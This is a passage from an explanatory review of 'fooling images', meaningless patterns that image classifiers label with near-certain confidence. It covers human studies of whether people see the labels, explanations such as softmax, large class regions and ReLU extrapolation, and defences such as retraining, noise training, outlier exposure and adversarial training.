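High confidence transferred much less well than the label did. Two networks of the same design both gave the same label with at least 99 per cent confidence to only 6.1 per cent of the ImageNet images, compared with 27.3 per cent of the digit images. Where two ImageNet networks agreed on the label, the one used in the search was more confident in 96.6 per cent of cases. A typical CPPN image seems to contain some features that any network would learn from the same photographs, along with details that the search tuned to one set of weights.

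### How they differ from adversarial examples

An adversarial example still has a correct label. When a network labels an altered image of a school bus an ostrich, people still call it a school bus. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, note that a person might dismiss the change as a harmless flaw in the image.

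The evolutionary algorithm starts from random noise or a very simple pattern, rather than a picture of something, and can change the image by any amount. None of the 1,000 labels is correct for the resulting fooling image, so the network's high confidence is as much an error as the particular label it assigns.

Nguyen and colleagues also say that an adversarial example is very close to a real photograph and just across the boundary between two classes, whereas a fooling image can be far from every training photograph and from any boundary. Their explanation for the high confidence is that a classifier learns only to separate the classes, and may assign each one a much larger region than real photographs occupy.

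People may be unable to see the change in an adversarial example, but they can see everything in a fooling image, so researchers can ask them what they see in it.

### Are the images really unrecognisable?

The 2015 paper describes the images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but this was the researchers' own judgement, and they qualified it. They wrote that people who didn't know the class would not name it, but that some images, such as those of a matchstick, a ping-pong ball and a pair of sunglasses, resemble their class once the label is known. They also entered some of the images in a juried art show at their university, which accepted about a third of submissions. The images were accepted and won an award.

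In an early test for the study of 3D objects, Lehman and colleagues asked 23 volunteers 20 questions. For each question, the volunteers ranked three images by how closely they resembled a named class. One image showed an object that the network assigned to that class with over 95 per cent confidence, another showed an object with about 20 per cent confidence, and the third showed a high-confidence object for a different class. The object for the different class never came first in the volunteers' combined ranking. However, the objects had to score well from six angles, which may have ruled out many meaningless patterns, and the volunteers knew which class to look for.

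Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested people on images from the 2015 study. They recruited groups of 200 people online, told them that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess the machine's answers. In the first experiment, each person saw 48 CPPN images and chose between two labels for each, AlexNet's own and one taken at random from the other 47 images. People chose AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. For 45 of the 48 images, more people chose AlexNet's label than the random one.

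Colour alone might explain that result. A person shown a round golden blob will prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" without seeing a bagel in it. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran the test again with AlexNet's first and second choices as the options, which for the golden blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". People still picked the first choice more often than the second on 71 per cent of the images. A harder version showed all 48 labels at once, and 88 per cent of people matched the network more often than chance. The figure was 90 per cent when the instructions didn't mention a machine and just asked "What is this?"

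Zhou and Firestone also tested people on eight of the static images. People saw all eight together, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the static image that matched best. They matched every image to its own label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone remark that a small object is often visible near the middle of these images on very close inspection.

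### The reply

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and argued that the headline percentages measure the wrong thing. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the network on one image on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched on two or more images, and half of those who matched on exactly one, as agreeing with the network above chance, so a person could disagree with AlexNet on 46 of the 48 images and still count as agreeing.

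If people chose labels without seeing the images, 26 per cent would match the network on two or more images and 37 per cent on exactly one. This rule adds half of the 37 to the 26, which would give 45 per cent agreement. Dujmović and colleagues prefer to report the average share of images on which people and the network chose the same label.

| Task in Zhou and Firestone | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
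|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| AlexNet's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match static to a label | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

Both sets of figures are correct, but they measure different things. The third column is good evidence that people were not guessing blindly. The fourth shows that, with 48 labels to choose from, people disagreed with AlexNet on about nine images in ten. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with it on at least half of the images.

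Agreement also varied widely from image to image. A few images, such as the chain-link fence, look like their class, and many people named them correctly. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. For about three quarters of all 48, the label people chose most often was not AlexNet's.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using rough cues such as colour and curvature to rule out unlikely labels. To test this, they showed people ten of the images with four labels for each. One group chose between AlexNet's label and three random ones, and agreed with AlexNet 49.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For the other group, the three alternatives shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that AlexNet called a volcano were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement in this group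 was 28.5 per cent, barely above chance.

This is the most informative of the study's experiments because AlexNet had the same alternatives to choose from. "Lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" are all ImageNet classes, yet the network still gave "volcano" more than 99 per cent confidence. To people, the orange curve suggested several bright, curved things, and they had almost no way to choose among them.

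The choice of image also mattered. The 2015 study produced five images for each of these ten classes, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class. New participants did well with the images chosen as most like the class, but they picked AlexNet's label less often than chance for those chosen as least like it. AlexNet was equally confident about both, so a network's confidence in a fooling image is a poor guide to whether people will see anything in it.

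### Static, digits and images that fool many networks

How often people agreed with the network also depended on how the images were made. In another experiment, 198 people chose from ten labels for each image, so random guesses would match the network's label 10 per cent of the time. For ImageNet classes, they agreed with the network on about 26 per cent of the images. For digits, they were slightly above chance with CPPN images and exactly at chance with static.

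Dujmović and colleagues then used a gradient method to make new static for ImageNet classes, starting from random pixels and continuing until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was over 99 per cent confident. People saw three of these images with photographs of the target class and tried to pick the matching one. They did no better than chance overall, and not significantly better than chance on any single image. By contrast, people had found something in the eight evolved static images. Of all the images in these studies, the gradient-made static best fits the description "unrecognisable".

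Zhou and Firestone had conjectured a limit on such cases. If an image's pattern is visible and fools many networks that are about as accurate as people, then people will tend to judge that the image resembles its target class. Dujmović and colleagues tested something close to this. From 10,000 images made with the 2015 method, they selected 20 to which at least nine out of ten different networks gave the same label with high confidence. People again chose the networks' label more often than chance when the wrong answers were random, but less often than chance when the wrong answers were competing ones.

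Two details of this experiment made agreement less likely. One of the researchers had first removed any image that plainly showed its class. The competing labels were also based on what 20 other people had said the images looked like, so they were the answers participants were most likely to choose instead. The conjecture therefore holds only in a weak form. Images that fool many networks look more like their target than like a random class, but no more like it than like other things with the same colours and shapes.

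Images would normally be called "unrecognisable" if people couldn't name the right class without a list of options, but neither group measured how often people can do this. Zhou and Firestone concede that people probably couldn't without some idea of the options. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it is a dog, and point out that a classifier's output can't show this difference because it has to be a label from its list. This explains why AlexNet chose "volcano" for an orange curve, but not why it was 99 per cent confident, since it could have divided its confidence among the volcano, the lighter, the missile and the lamp.

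## Why is a network so confident about an image that shows nothing?

The softmax function makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to 1, so a network must favour some label even for static, unless all the classes tie. But softmax doesn't require high confidence, since 0.1 per cent for each of 1,000 classes also adds up to 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) say in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a softmax classifier should ideally give all classes nearly equal probability when it is shown a "rubbish class" example, their term for an image that belongs to none of the classes.

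They also tested how much the softmax contributes to this false confidence. They ran 10,000 images of random noise through a network trained on handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 50 per cent. The error rate was 98.35 per cent. It fell to 68 per cent when they replaced the softmax with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, which can all be near zero at once. The softmax's lack of a "none of these" answer therefore explains some of the false confidence, but most of the errors remained after the softmax was replaced.

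This was an extreme test, because about two-thirds of the values in such noise lie outside the 0 to 1 range used for the digits. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used smoothed noise that stayed within the range. Average confidence in the top label was 46 per cent for a digit network and 82.5 per cent for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Confidence spread evenly across ten classes would be 10 per cent for each. Both networks were more confident about real test images, at 99 and 95 per cent respectively.

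### Class regions much larger than the data

AlexNet is a discriminative model, which means that it learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. A generative model also learns p(x), which measures how probable the image itself is among images like those in the training data. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

Suppose there are only two classes, volcano and table lamp, and they are equally common. An orange curve has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ among pictures of volcanoes and 10⁻⁵⁴ among pictures of lamps. It is very unlikely as either, but 10,000 times more likely as a volcano, so p(volcano|x) is 99.99 per cent. This confidence is correct if the image has to be one of the two. The image's overall probability, p(x), is tiny, which would show that it doesn't resemble either class, but a discriminative model doesn't compute p(x).

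Nguyen and colleagues base their leading hypothesis on this difference. They suggest that each class's region also includes much of the empty space around its photographs, and that a few distinguishing features are enough to place an image deep inside that region.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested whether the regions really are that large. They started from random noise, used gradient ascent to raise the log-probability of a class, and stopped once the network's confidence passed 90 per cent. After each step they clipped the pixel values to keep them between 0 and 1. They collected many such images for each class and calculated the number of directions in which the images varied:

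d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the images along one of their main directions of variation. If the images varied equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d would be 10.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so images can vary in 3,072 independent directions. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10 directions, while the images that a standard network confidently assigned to that class varied in about 3,060. On ImageNet, which has 150,528 possible directions, photographs varied in about 20 and a standard network's high-confidence images varied in more than 130,000.

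An image can't have over 90 per cent confidence for two classes at once, so the ten regions don't overlap, and on average each takes up at most a tenth of image space. Salvatore and colleagues' conclusion that each region fills nearly all of the space therefore can't be literally true. The number d measures how widely the images are spread, and images that start as random noise are already widely spread. A better measure is how far the search had to move the noise. For the networks with the highest values of d, this distance was close to zero compared with the distance between two random images, and it was slightly shorter for searches that started from photographs. Almost any starting image therefore has a high-confidence image of every class nearby.

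They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of which had been trained to resist adversarial examples. The more resistant networks had lower values of d, down to about 250. In the most resistant ones, a few of the images for the classes with the lowest d looked like horses, dogs or deer, but nearly all the rest looked like noise. This is only a correlation, but the hypothesis predicts it.

The same paper includes a test without a softmax, using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Ordinary photographs score about 0.3 for a simple caption that describes them. The search found images of noise that scored at least 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom", and others that scored just as high for a caption of random letters. This kind of failure therefore does not require a fixed list of classes.

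### Would a generative model be harder to fool?

Nguyen and colleagues expected generative models to be harder to fool, because a model that computes p(x), the probability of an image x, could lower its confidence when p(x) is low. They couldn't test this on ImageNet because the generative models of the time did not scale to such large images.

The first large tests went badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained three types of generative model on CIFAR-10, whose classes include dogs, trucks and horses. The models assigned a higher p(x) to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data.

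In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest that the most probable images need not be typical ones. For example, a bell-shaped distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples from it lie about 55 standard deviations away (the square root of 3,072), because small deviations in so many directions add up. A point at the centre is "more probable" than any of the samples but resembles none of them. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore check whether a model's p(x) values are unusually high or unusually low. This check caught several of the cases that the simpler test had missed, though these were ordinary images from other collections, not images optimised to pass.

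Generative models can also label images, by comparing p(x|y) across the classes. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that such classifiers have significant advantages when test photographs differ from the training photographs in realistic ways, but that the best-known kind, based on diffusion models, still takes too much computation to be practical. But a classifier that only compares p(x|y) would still call the orange curve a volcano with 99.99 per cent confidence, because it uses the same ratio. To avoid this, it would also have to check p(x). Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that a generative model of digits misclassified 0.88 per cent of ordinary examples and 97.5 per cent of adversarial ones.

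### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that a search reaches large class regions so easily because networks behave almost like linear functions. The size of the regions doesn't explain why the search reaches them easily.

Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of n input numbers, and the weights have an average size of m. Now change every input by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change raises the score, by εmn in total. If CaffeNet's 154,587 inputs had an average weight of 0.001 and each changed by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score would rise by

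154,587 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5.

A person would hardly notice the change. If each change were in a random direction instead, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.004.

A fooling image can change much more than that, because it doesn't have to resemble any particular photograph. Changes of 0.1 would raise the score by about 15. If 1,000 classes each started at 0.1 per cent and the other scores stayed the same, this would raise the chosen class to 99.98 per cent. The image would still look like noise, because each pixel's change follows the sign of its weight and the changes don't have to form a shape.

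Goodfellow and colleagues supported the idea with two experiments on noise. A linear classifier of digits, with no hidden layers, made errors on 59.8 per cent of their noise images, so the problem doesn't require a deep network. On CIFAR-10, a single gradient step from random noise produced an image that the network assigned to a chosen class 75 per cent of the time, averaged over the ten classes. The step always worked for frogs and trucks, but only a quarter of the time for airplanes. They called the 2015 study's evolutionary search overkill, though they said ImageNet might need it.

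The first of two good objections to the linear explanation as originally stated comes from Tanay and Griffin (2016). *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* describes two classes of simple 100-by-100 images that a linear classifier separates perfectly. Changing an image from one class along the direction of the classifier's weights produced a genuine image of the other class rather than an adversarial example. So linearity is not enough on its own, and the weights also have to point in directions that don't correspond to real differences between the classes.

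The other objection is that real networks are not very linear, even over short distances. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculated exactly how a network's output changes along the straight line from an image to an adversarial version of it. The line crossed many linear pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did. The gradient would be constant along the line if the network were linear there, but it differed from the starting gradient by over 250 per cent on average.

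This rules out the strict version of the explanation. But a method that uses only the starting gradient still works well. With changes of 0.25 per pixel, it made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit networks misclassify 89.4 per cent of test images. The basic argument requires only that the many small effects don't cancel out, which can be true even if the slopes change a lot along the way.

### Why confidence tends to 100 per cent far from the data

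Hein and colleagues proved that for a large family of networks, high confidence far from the training data is unavoidable. If you multiply all the values of almost any image by a larger and larger number, the network's confidence in one of the classes tends to 1. The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with average or max pooling, in which the only other non-linear step is ReLU (the function that replaces negative values with zero) or a close variant.

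The proof has four steps.

1. A ReLU either passes a value on unchanged or replaces it with zero. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is affine, meaning that each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There are only finitely many on-off patterns, so image space divides into finitely many pieces, each with its own weights and constants. Each piece has flat sides and is convex: a straight line that leaves it never comes back.
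2. The images αx lie on a ray that starts at the all-zero image and passes through x. The ray can't return to a piece it has left, and there are finitely many pieces, so it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
3. In that last piece, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the list of weights for the class and aₖ is its constant. Let k be the class with the largest vₖ·x. Its lead over any other class r is

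   α(vₖ − vᵣ)·x + (aₖ − aᵣ),

   which grows in proportion to α once the constants no longer matter.
4. The confidence in class k is 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over all the other classes). Every lead grows without limit, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

Step 3 requires a single class to have the largest vₖ·x. The theorem therefore assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a piece, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Ties can then occur only for a vanishingly small share of images, which is why the theorem is stated for "almost any" image.

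Confidence rises quickly with the lead, even when there are many classes:

| Lead over every other class | Confidence, 2 classes | Confidence, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.7% |
| 15 | 99.99997% | 99.97% |

Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, doesn't change the limit. The input just has to move further along the ray to reach the same confidence.

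Not every classifier is confident about such images. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each score is a sum of terms that shrink rapidly with distance from a stored example. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so the network spreads its confidence evenly across the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network made no errors on their noise images. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and every deeper version the researchers tried that resisted adversarial changes had a high error rate even on its training data.

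### Why the theorem doesn't explain ordinary fooling images

The theorem requires α to grow without limit, but pixel values can't. A pixel at half brightness can only double before it reaches the maximum. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, whose values lie between 0 and 1.

They measured how far along the ray an image has to be in practice, by scaling up random noise until the network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median α was 1.5 for digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Most of the scaled images were therefore far outside the valid range. When they clipped the values to between 0 and 1, the networks were still over 95 per cent confident about at least 98.7 per cent of the images. The theorem can't explain this, because clipping takes an image off the ray. Clipping at an α of 8.1 sets about 88 per cent of the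 values to the maximum, which leaves a mostly white image with darker and coloured specks.

Hein and colleagues also searched more directly for high-confidence images, again keeping pixel values within the valid range. When they let gradient ascent change each value in their smoothed noise by up to 0.3, average confidence reached 100 per cent, rounded to three digits, on all four datasets they tested.

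Networks that the theorem does not cover can be fooled too. Gupta and colleagues repeated the 2015 pixel search with its original settings and found a median confidence of 29 per cent for ResNet-50, a ReLU network, and 95 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The transformer is outside the theorem's scope because it uses a smoother function than ReLU, and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard average and spread. In another search, they started from a black image and changed one random value at a time, keeping each change that raised the confidence. The transformer's median confidence reached 99.6 per cent with fewer than 4 per cent of the pixels changed. These images were still almost entirely black, whereas the theorem concerns images with enormous pixel values.

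*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) shows why the theorem fails for such networks. Doubling a large enough input hardly changes the output of a layer normalisation step, so the network's output can't keep growing. The paper proves that a single such step keeps the average output bounded in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, and small networks on one-dimensional problems behaved the same way. But a bounded output can still be confident. If the two class scores in a two-class classifier could differ by at most 10, its confidence could still reach 99.995 per cent.

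Large class regions and accumulated small changes explain fooling images within the normal range better than the theorem does. Experiments directly support both explanations for these images, and neither depends on ReLU.

### Most unfamiliar images don't produce near certainty

Fooling images have to be searched for because networks are not this confident about everything unfamiliar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks often become much more cautious instead. They tested networks on eight datasets with inputs that differed more and more from the training data, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. As the difference grew, the predictions tended to drift towards the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its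 share of the training data.

They traced this to the later layers, where unfamiliar images produced weaker activations. As the signal from the image weakens, the output depends more on the network's built-in constants, which were found to encode roughly the cautious answer. Kang and colleagues name adversarial inputs as an exception. Fooling images fit this exception, because a search guided by confidence favours patterns that keep the signal strong. The drift towards the cautious answer is also only a tendency, since average confidence on smoothed noise was still 82.5 per cent.

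A network's internal activations may show that something is wrong with an image even when its output is confident. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered images heavily while making sure that a network still gave them their original, correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a separate recognition model used as a stand-in for people got only about 49 per cent of them right, and five people in a pilot also found them hard to recognise. Detectors based on the network's confidence, or on a related score computed from its logits, caught none of the images. A detector that compared the network's internal activations with those for normal images caught all of them, until Borji optimised the images to evade it as well.

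## Can fooling be prevented, and are current models still fooled?

The most direct defence is to add fooling images to the training data under their own label. Nguyen and colleagues tried this in their 2015 study.

1. Train a network on the ordinary classes.
2. Evolve CPPN images that this network classifies with high confidence.
3. Add them to the training set as an extra class.
4. Train a new network on the larger set, evolve new images against it, and go back to step 3.

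Half of the added images came from the last generation of each evolutionary run and half from the first, so the extra class also contained simple early patterns.

Retraining on fooling images did not prevent fooling on handwritten digits. The first retrained network learned from 6,000 fooling images and each later one from another 1,000, until fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence for newly evolved images dipped to 72.5 per cent for the fourth network and 76.1 per cent for the seventh, but returned to 99.15 per cent for the fifteenth. According to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, error rates stayed around 1 per cent even on test sets that included earlier fooling images. The networks had therefore learned to recognise those earlier images, but evolution still produced new ones that fooled them.

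On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The extra class held 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class, and retraining without this imbalance did not prevent fooling. The retrained network classified ordinary photographs as accurately as the original network did.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the retraining worked better on ImageNet because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. This is plausible, since a digit is a few smooth strokes on a plain background. To check what the retrained network had learned, they gave it 70 recognisable images that people had bred on PicBreeder. It put 45 of them in the extra class, although its training data had included no CPPN images like these.

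The network had therefore learned to recognise a style of drawing, whether or not the drawing showed anything. This makes it harder to fool with a CPPN search, but gives little reason to expect protection against static or gradient-made images, which the study does not report testing. Later, *Controversial stimuli* (2019) optimised images so that two networks would detect different digits in them. A small network trained partly on varied non-digit images still detected digits in some of the optimised images that people could not recognise.

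### Averaging several networks

A second network often gives a different label to an image evolved on the first, so a group of networks might be harder to fool than one. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidences of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, and evolved images to raise the average. After 4,000 generations, the average was at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median across all classes was 65.2 per cent.

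An average of 90 per cent requires each network to be at least 70 per cent confident, because the other two can contribute at most 100 per cent each. The search therefore found patterns that fooled all three. The earlier transfer tests made this look harder than it was, because their images had evolved on only one network. The ensemble did make fooling harder, but the difference between the medians overstates the benefit, because the ensemble search ran for 1,000 fewer generations than the one that reached 88 per cent on AlexNet.

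### Training for low confidence on noise

Instead of adding a class, Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their confidence evenly when the input is noise. For a photograph x with the label y and a noise image z, the program minimises

−log p(y|x) + λ log maxₖ p(k|z),

averaged over many photographs and noise images. The first term is the usual training error. The second is the logarithm of the network's highest confidence on the noise. With ten classes, it is 0 if the network is certain and −2.3 if every class gets 10 per cent, so lowering it pushes the network towards an even spread. They set λ to 1 and used as many noise images as photographs. Half of the noise consisted of training images with their pixels shuffled, and half of random values, all of it then blurred.

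Someone can still search near the noise for an image that the network classifies with high confidence, so their second method runs this search during training. For each noise image, the program takes 40 gradient steps to raise the network's highest confidence in any class, without changing any pixel by more than 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. It then trains the network to have low confidence on the resulting image. The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks in their top label.

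| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise optimised for confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on plain noise stopped the network from classifying plain noise with high confidence but had almost no effect on fooling images. Training on worst-case noise prevented both errors, even though the search for fooling images ran for 200 steps in testing, compared with 40 in training. Neither method noticeably reduced accuracy on the classes the network was trained to recognise.

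The last row shows that the protection is narrow. The special training left the networks just as confident about images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 other classes. Some of that confidence is reasonable, since a pickup truck resembles a truck, but most of the CIFAR-100 classes have no similar class among those the networks learned.

Protection against other kinds of noise was uneven too. Scaled-up and clipped noise had fooled ordinary networks almost every time. Worst-case training cut the share of these images classified with over 95 per cent confidence to zero for the digit network and 3.4 per cent for the CIFAR-10 network, but only to 50.2 per cent for the house-number network. For inputs outside the valid range, their theorem about ReLU networks applies however the network is trained.

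### Training on unrelated photographs

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real images in place of noise. They continued training a trained classifier on its own labelled photographs together with a large, varied collection of other images. For the other images, they added a penalty that is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. They then tested the network on kinds of image that were in neither set.

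To measure the effect, they treated low confidence as a warning that an image is unfamiliar. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar images, the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9 to 9.5 per cent for CIFAR-10, from 66.3 to 14.0 per cent for a 200-class version of ImageNet, and from 62.7 to 38.5 per cent for CIFAR-100.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 network improved as the number of outlier classes rose from 10 to 30, but hardly at all after that. About 1 per cent of a collection of 80 million small images was often enough. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead made outliers by adding noise to the training photographs, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. They also tried adding a reject class, much like the extra class in the 2015 study, but it was less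 effective than lowering confidence in the existing classes.

These tests used existing photographs, textures, symbols and random noise, none of it optimised against the network. They measure how well a network detects unfamiliar images in general, so they are much weaker evidence about fooling images. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 network in the table above also appeared safe when tested on random noise, but a search then found nearby images that it classified with 98.5 per cent confidence.

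### Rejecting improbable images

A generative model could filter the classifier's inputs, so that the system gives no label to an image whose likelihood, p(x), falls below a threshold. This requires a model that assigns low likelihoods to unfamiliar images, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that unfamiliar images of house numbers received high ones.

They express p(x) in bits per dimension, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each number in an image. A lower figure means a more probable image. Their main model, trained on CIFAR-10, needed 3.464 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.389 for images of house numbers. Over the 3,072 numbers in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, and each bit doubles the probability. Any threshold that accepted most of the photographs would also accept the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability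 to CIFAR-10 photographs. For a simplified version of the model, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the higher probability of house numbers by the averages and variances of the pixel values in the two collections.

Hendrycks and colleagues ran a similar test on another type of generative model, PixelCNN++. They calculated how often it rated an unfamiliar image as less probable than a familiar one, which would be 50 per cent by chance. For house numbers the figure was 15.8 per cent, so a filter that rejected improbable images would have done worse than chance. Training with varied outliers raised the figure to 75.8 per cent. Without this training, the model separated Gaussian noise from photographs perfectly, but scored only 44.2 per cent on noise made of two extreme values.

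Another approach is to build the classifier from generative models, one for each class. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) did this for handwritten digits, with a modified softmax. The researchers started from random noise and used gradient ascent to search for images that a network classified as a chosen digit with at least 90 per cent probability. They report that their generative classifier, unlike others they tested, did not give confident answers for images far from the training data.

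*Controversial stimuli* later included this classifier in its search. One image was optimised so that this classifier would detect a 9 with high certainty while a different generative classifier detected a 0. That image shows that a search can make two generative classifiers disagree, but not that this classifier accepts static. Both projects used digits, which are far easier to model than photographs.

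A different network design can also lower confidence, at least on images made for another model. In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017), one version of a digit classifier had an average confidence of 98.5 per cent on "rubbish" images. Higher-order versions of the same design had about 10 per cent confidence on the same images, showing no preference among the ten digits. As with the ensemble, we learn little from these images about what a search on the new model would find.

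### Adversarial training

The cures so far try to lower confidence on unfamiliar images. Adversarial training has a different aim, which is to stop tiny changes to a familiar image from altering its label. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average error L(x, y; θ) as small as possible over the training photographs x and their labels y. Adversarial training looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

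The inner maximum is the worst error that an attacker can cause by adding a change δ of size at most ε to the photograph. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to make that worst case as good as possible. In practice, each training step has three parts:

1. Start from a photograph, with a small random change.
2. Take gradient steps on the pixels to increase the error. If the total change exceeds ε, scale it back.
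3. Update the weights so that the network gives the altered photograph its original label.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that adversarial training makes plain activation maximisation produce recognisable images, even though the training does not involve feature visualisation. They compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially, and maximised the activation of single neurons in the layer just before the class outputs. The searches started from photographs or noise and used no penalty to make the images look natural.

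The search easily raised a neuron's activation in the ordinary network, but the resulting images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. In the adversarially trained network, it produced recognisable features, and different starting images led to the same feature for a given neuron. These features also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most, which is evidence that they were not artefacts of the search.

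Class outputs behave the same way. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes by increasing the score of the chosen class. The pictures look realistic enough to compare with those from generative models. Their Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently and with variety, was 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 332 for real photographs. A second measure compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On that measure they scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4.

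Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by calling their pictures "essentially adversarial examples". Such images transfer between networks, so they can raise the confidence of the network that computes the Inception Score without looking as realistic as the score suggests. Each search also began with an image that already had roughly the right colours and layout, because it was drawn at random from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the class.

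The method reduces accuracy. The network used to make these pictures classified only 45 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, fewer than AlexNet.

### Why the pictures become readable

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that adversarial training forces a network to ignore changes smaller than ε, which people don't notice either. The network then has to rely more on features that people can see.

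An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a network can identify a zebra by its stripes or by a faint speckle common in photographs of zebras, and either feature adds 5 to the zebra score. Drawing the stripes takes a change of size 40, while adding the speckle takes a change of size 2. If ε is 3, an attacker can add the whole speckle to any photograph of a horse, or erase it from a photograph of a zebra, but can add only three fortieths of the stripes, which raises the score by less than 0.4. The speckle then no longer helps to predict the label, so training reduces its weight. After that, a search for an image with a high zebra score has to draw stripes, because the small change that adds the speckle no longer raises the score much.

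Adversarial training also addresses the problem of many small changes adding up, because it penalises a network for weights that let a small total change to the image change a score a lot. These are the same weights that make noise so effective as a fooling image.

In another experiment that supports their explanation, Engstrom and colleagues changed one photograph until its activations in the layer before the output matched those of a second photograph. On the ordinary network, small changes were enough, and the picture still looked like the first photograph. On the adversarially trained network, the activations stayed far apart until the changes were much larger than ε, and by then the picture resembled the second photograph, even when that photograph came from a class that was not in the training data.

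A second proposed reason is that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the image manifold, the thin region of image space that natural images occupy. Each step of a search would then lead towards other natural-looking images. *MAGIC* (2022), which generates images from a classifier, cites this conjecture. The two reasons are compatible, because if a network does not respond to invisible patterns, its gradient should not point towards them. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) relies on the same property, using the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier to guide an image generator.

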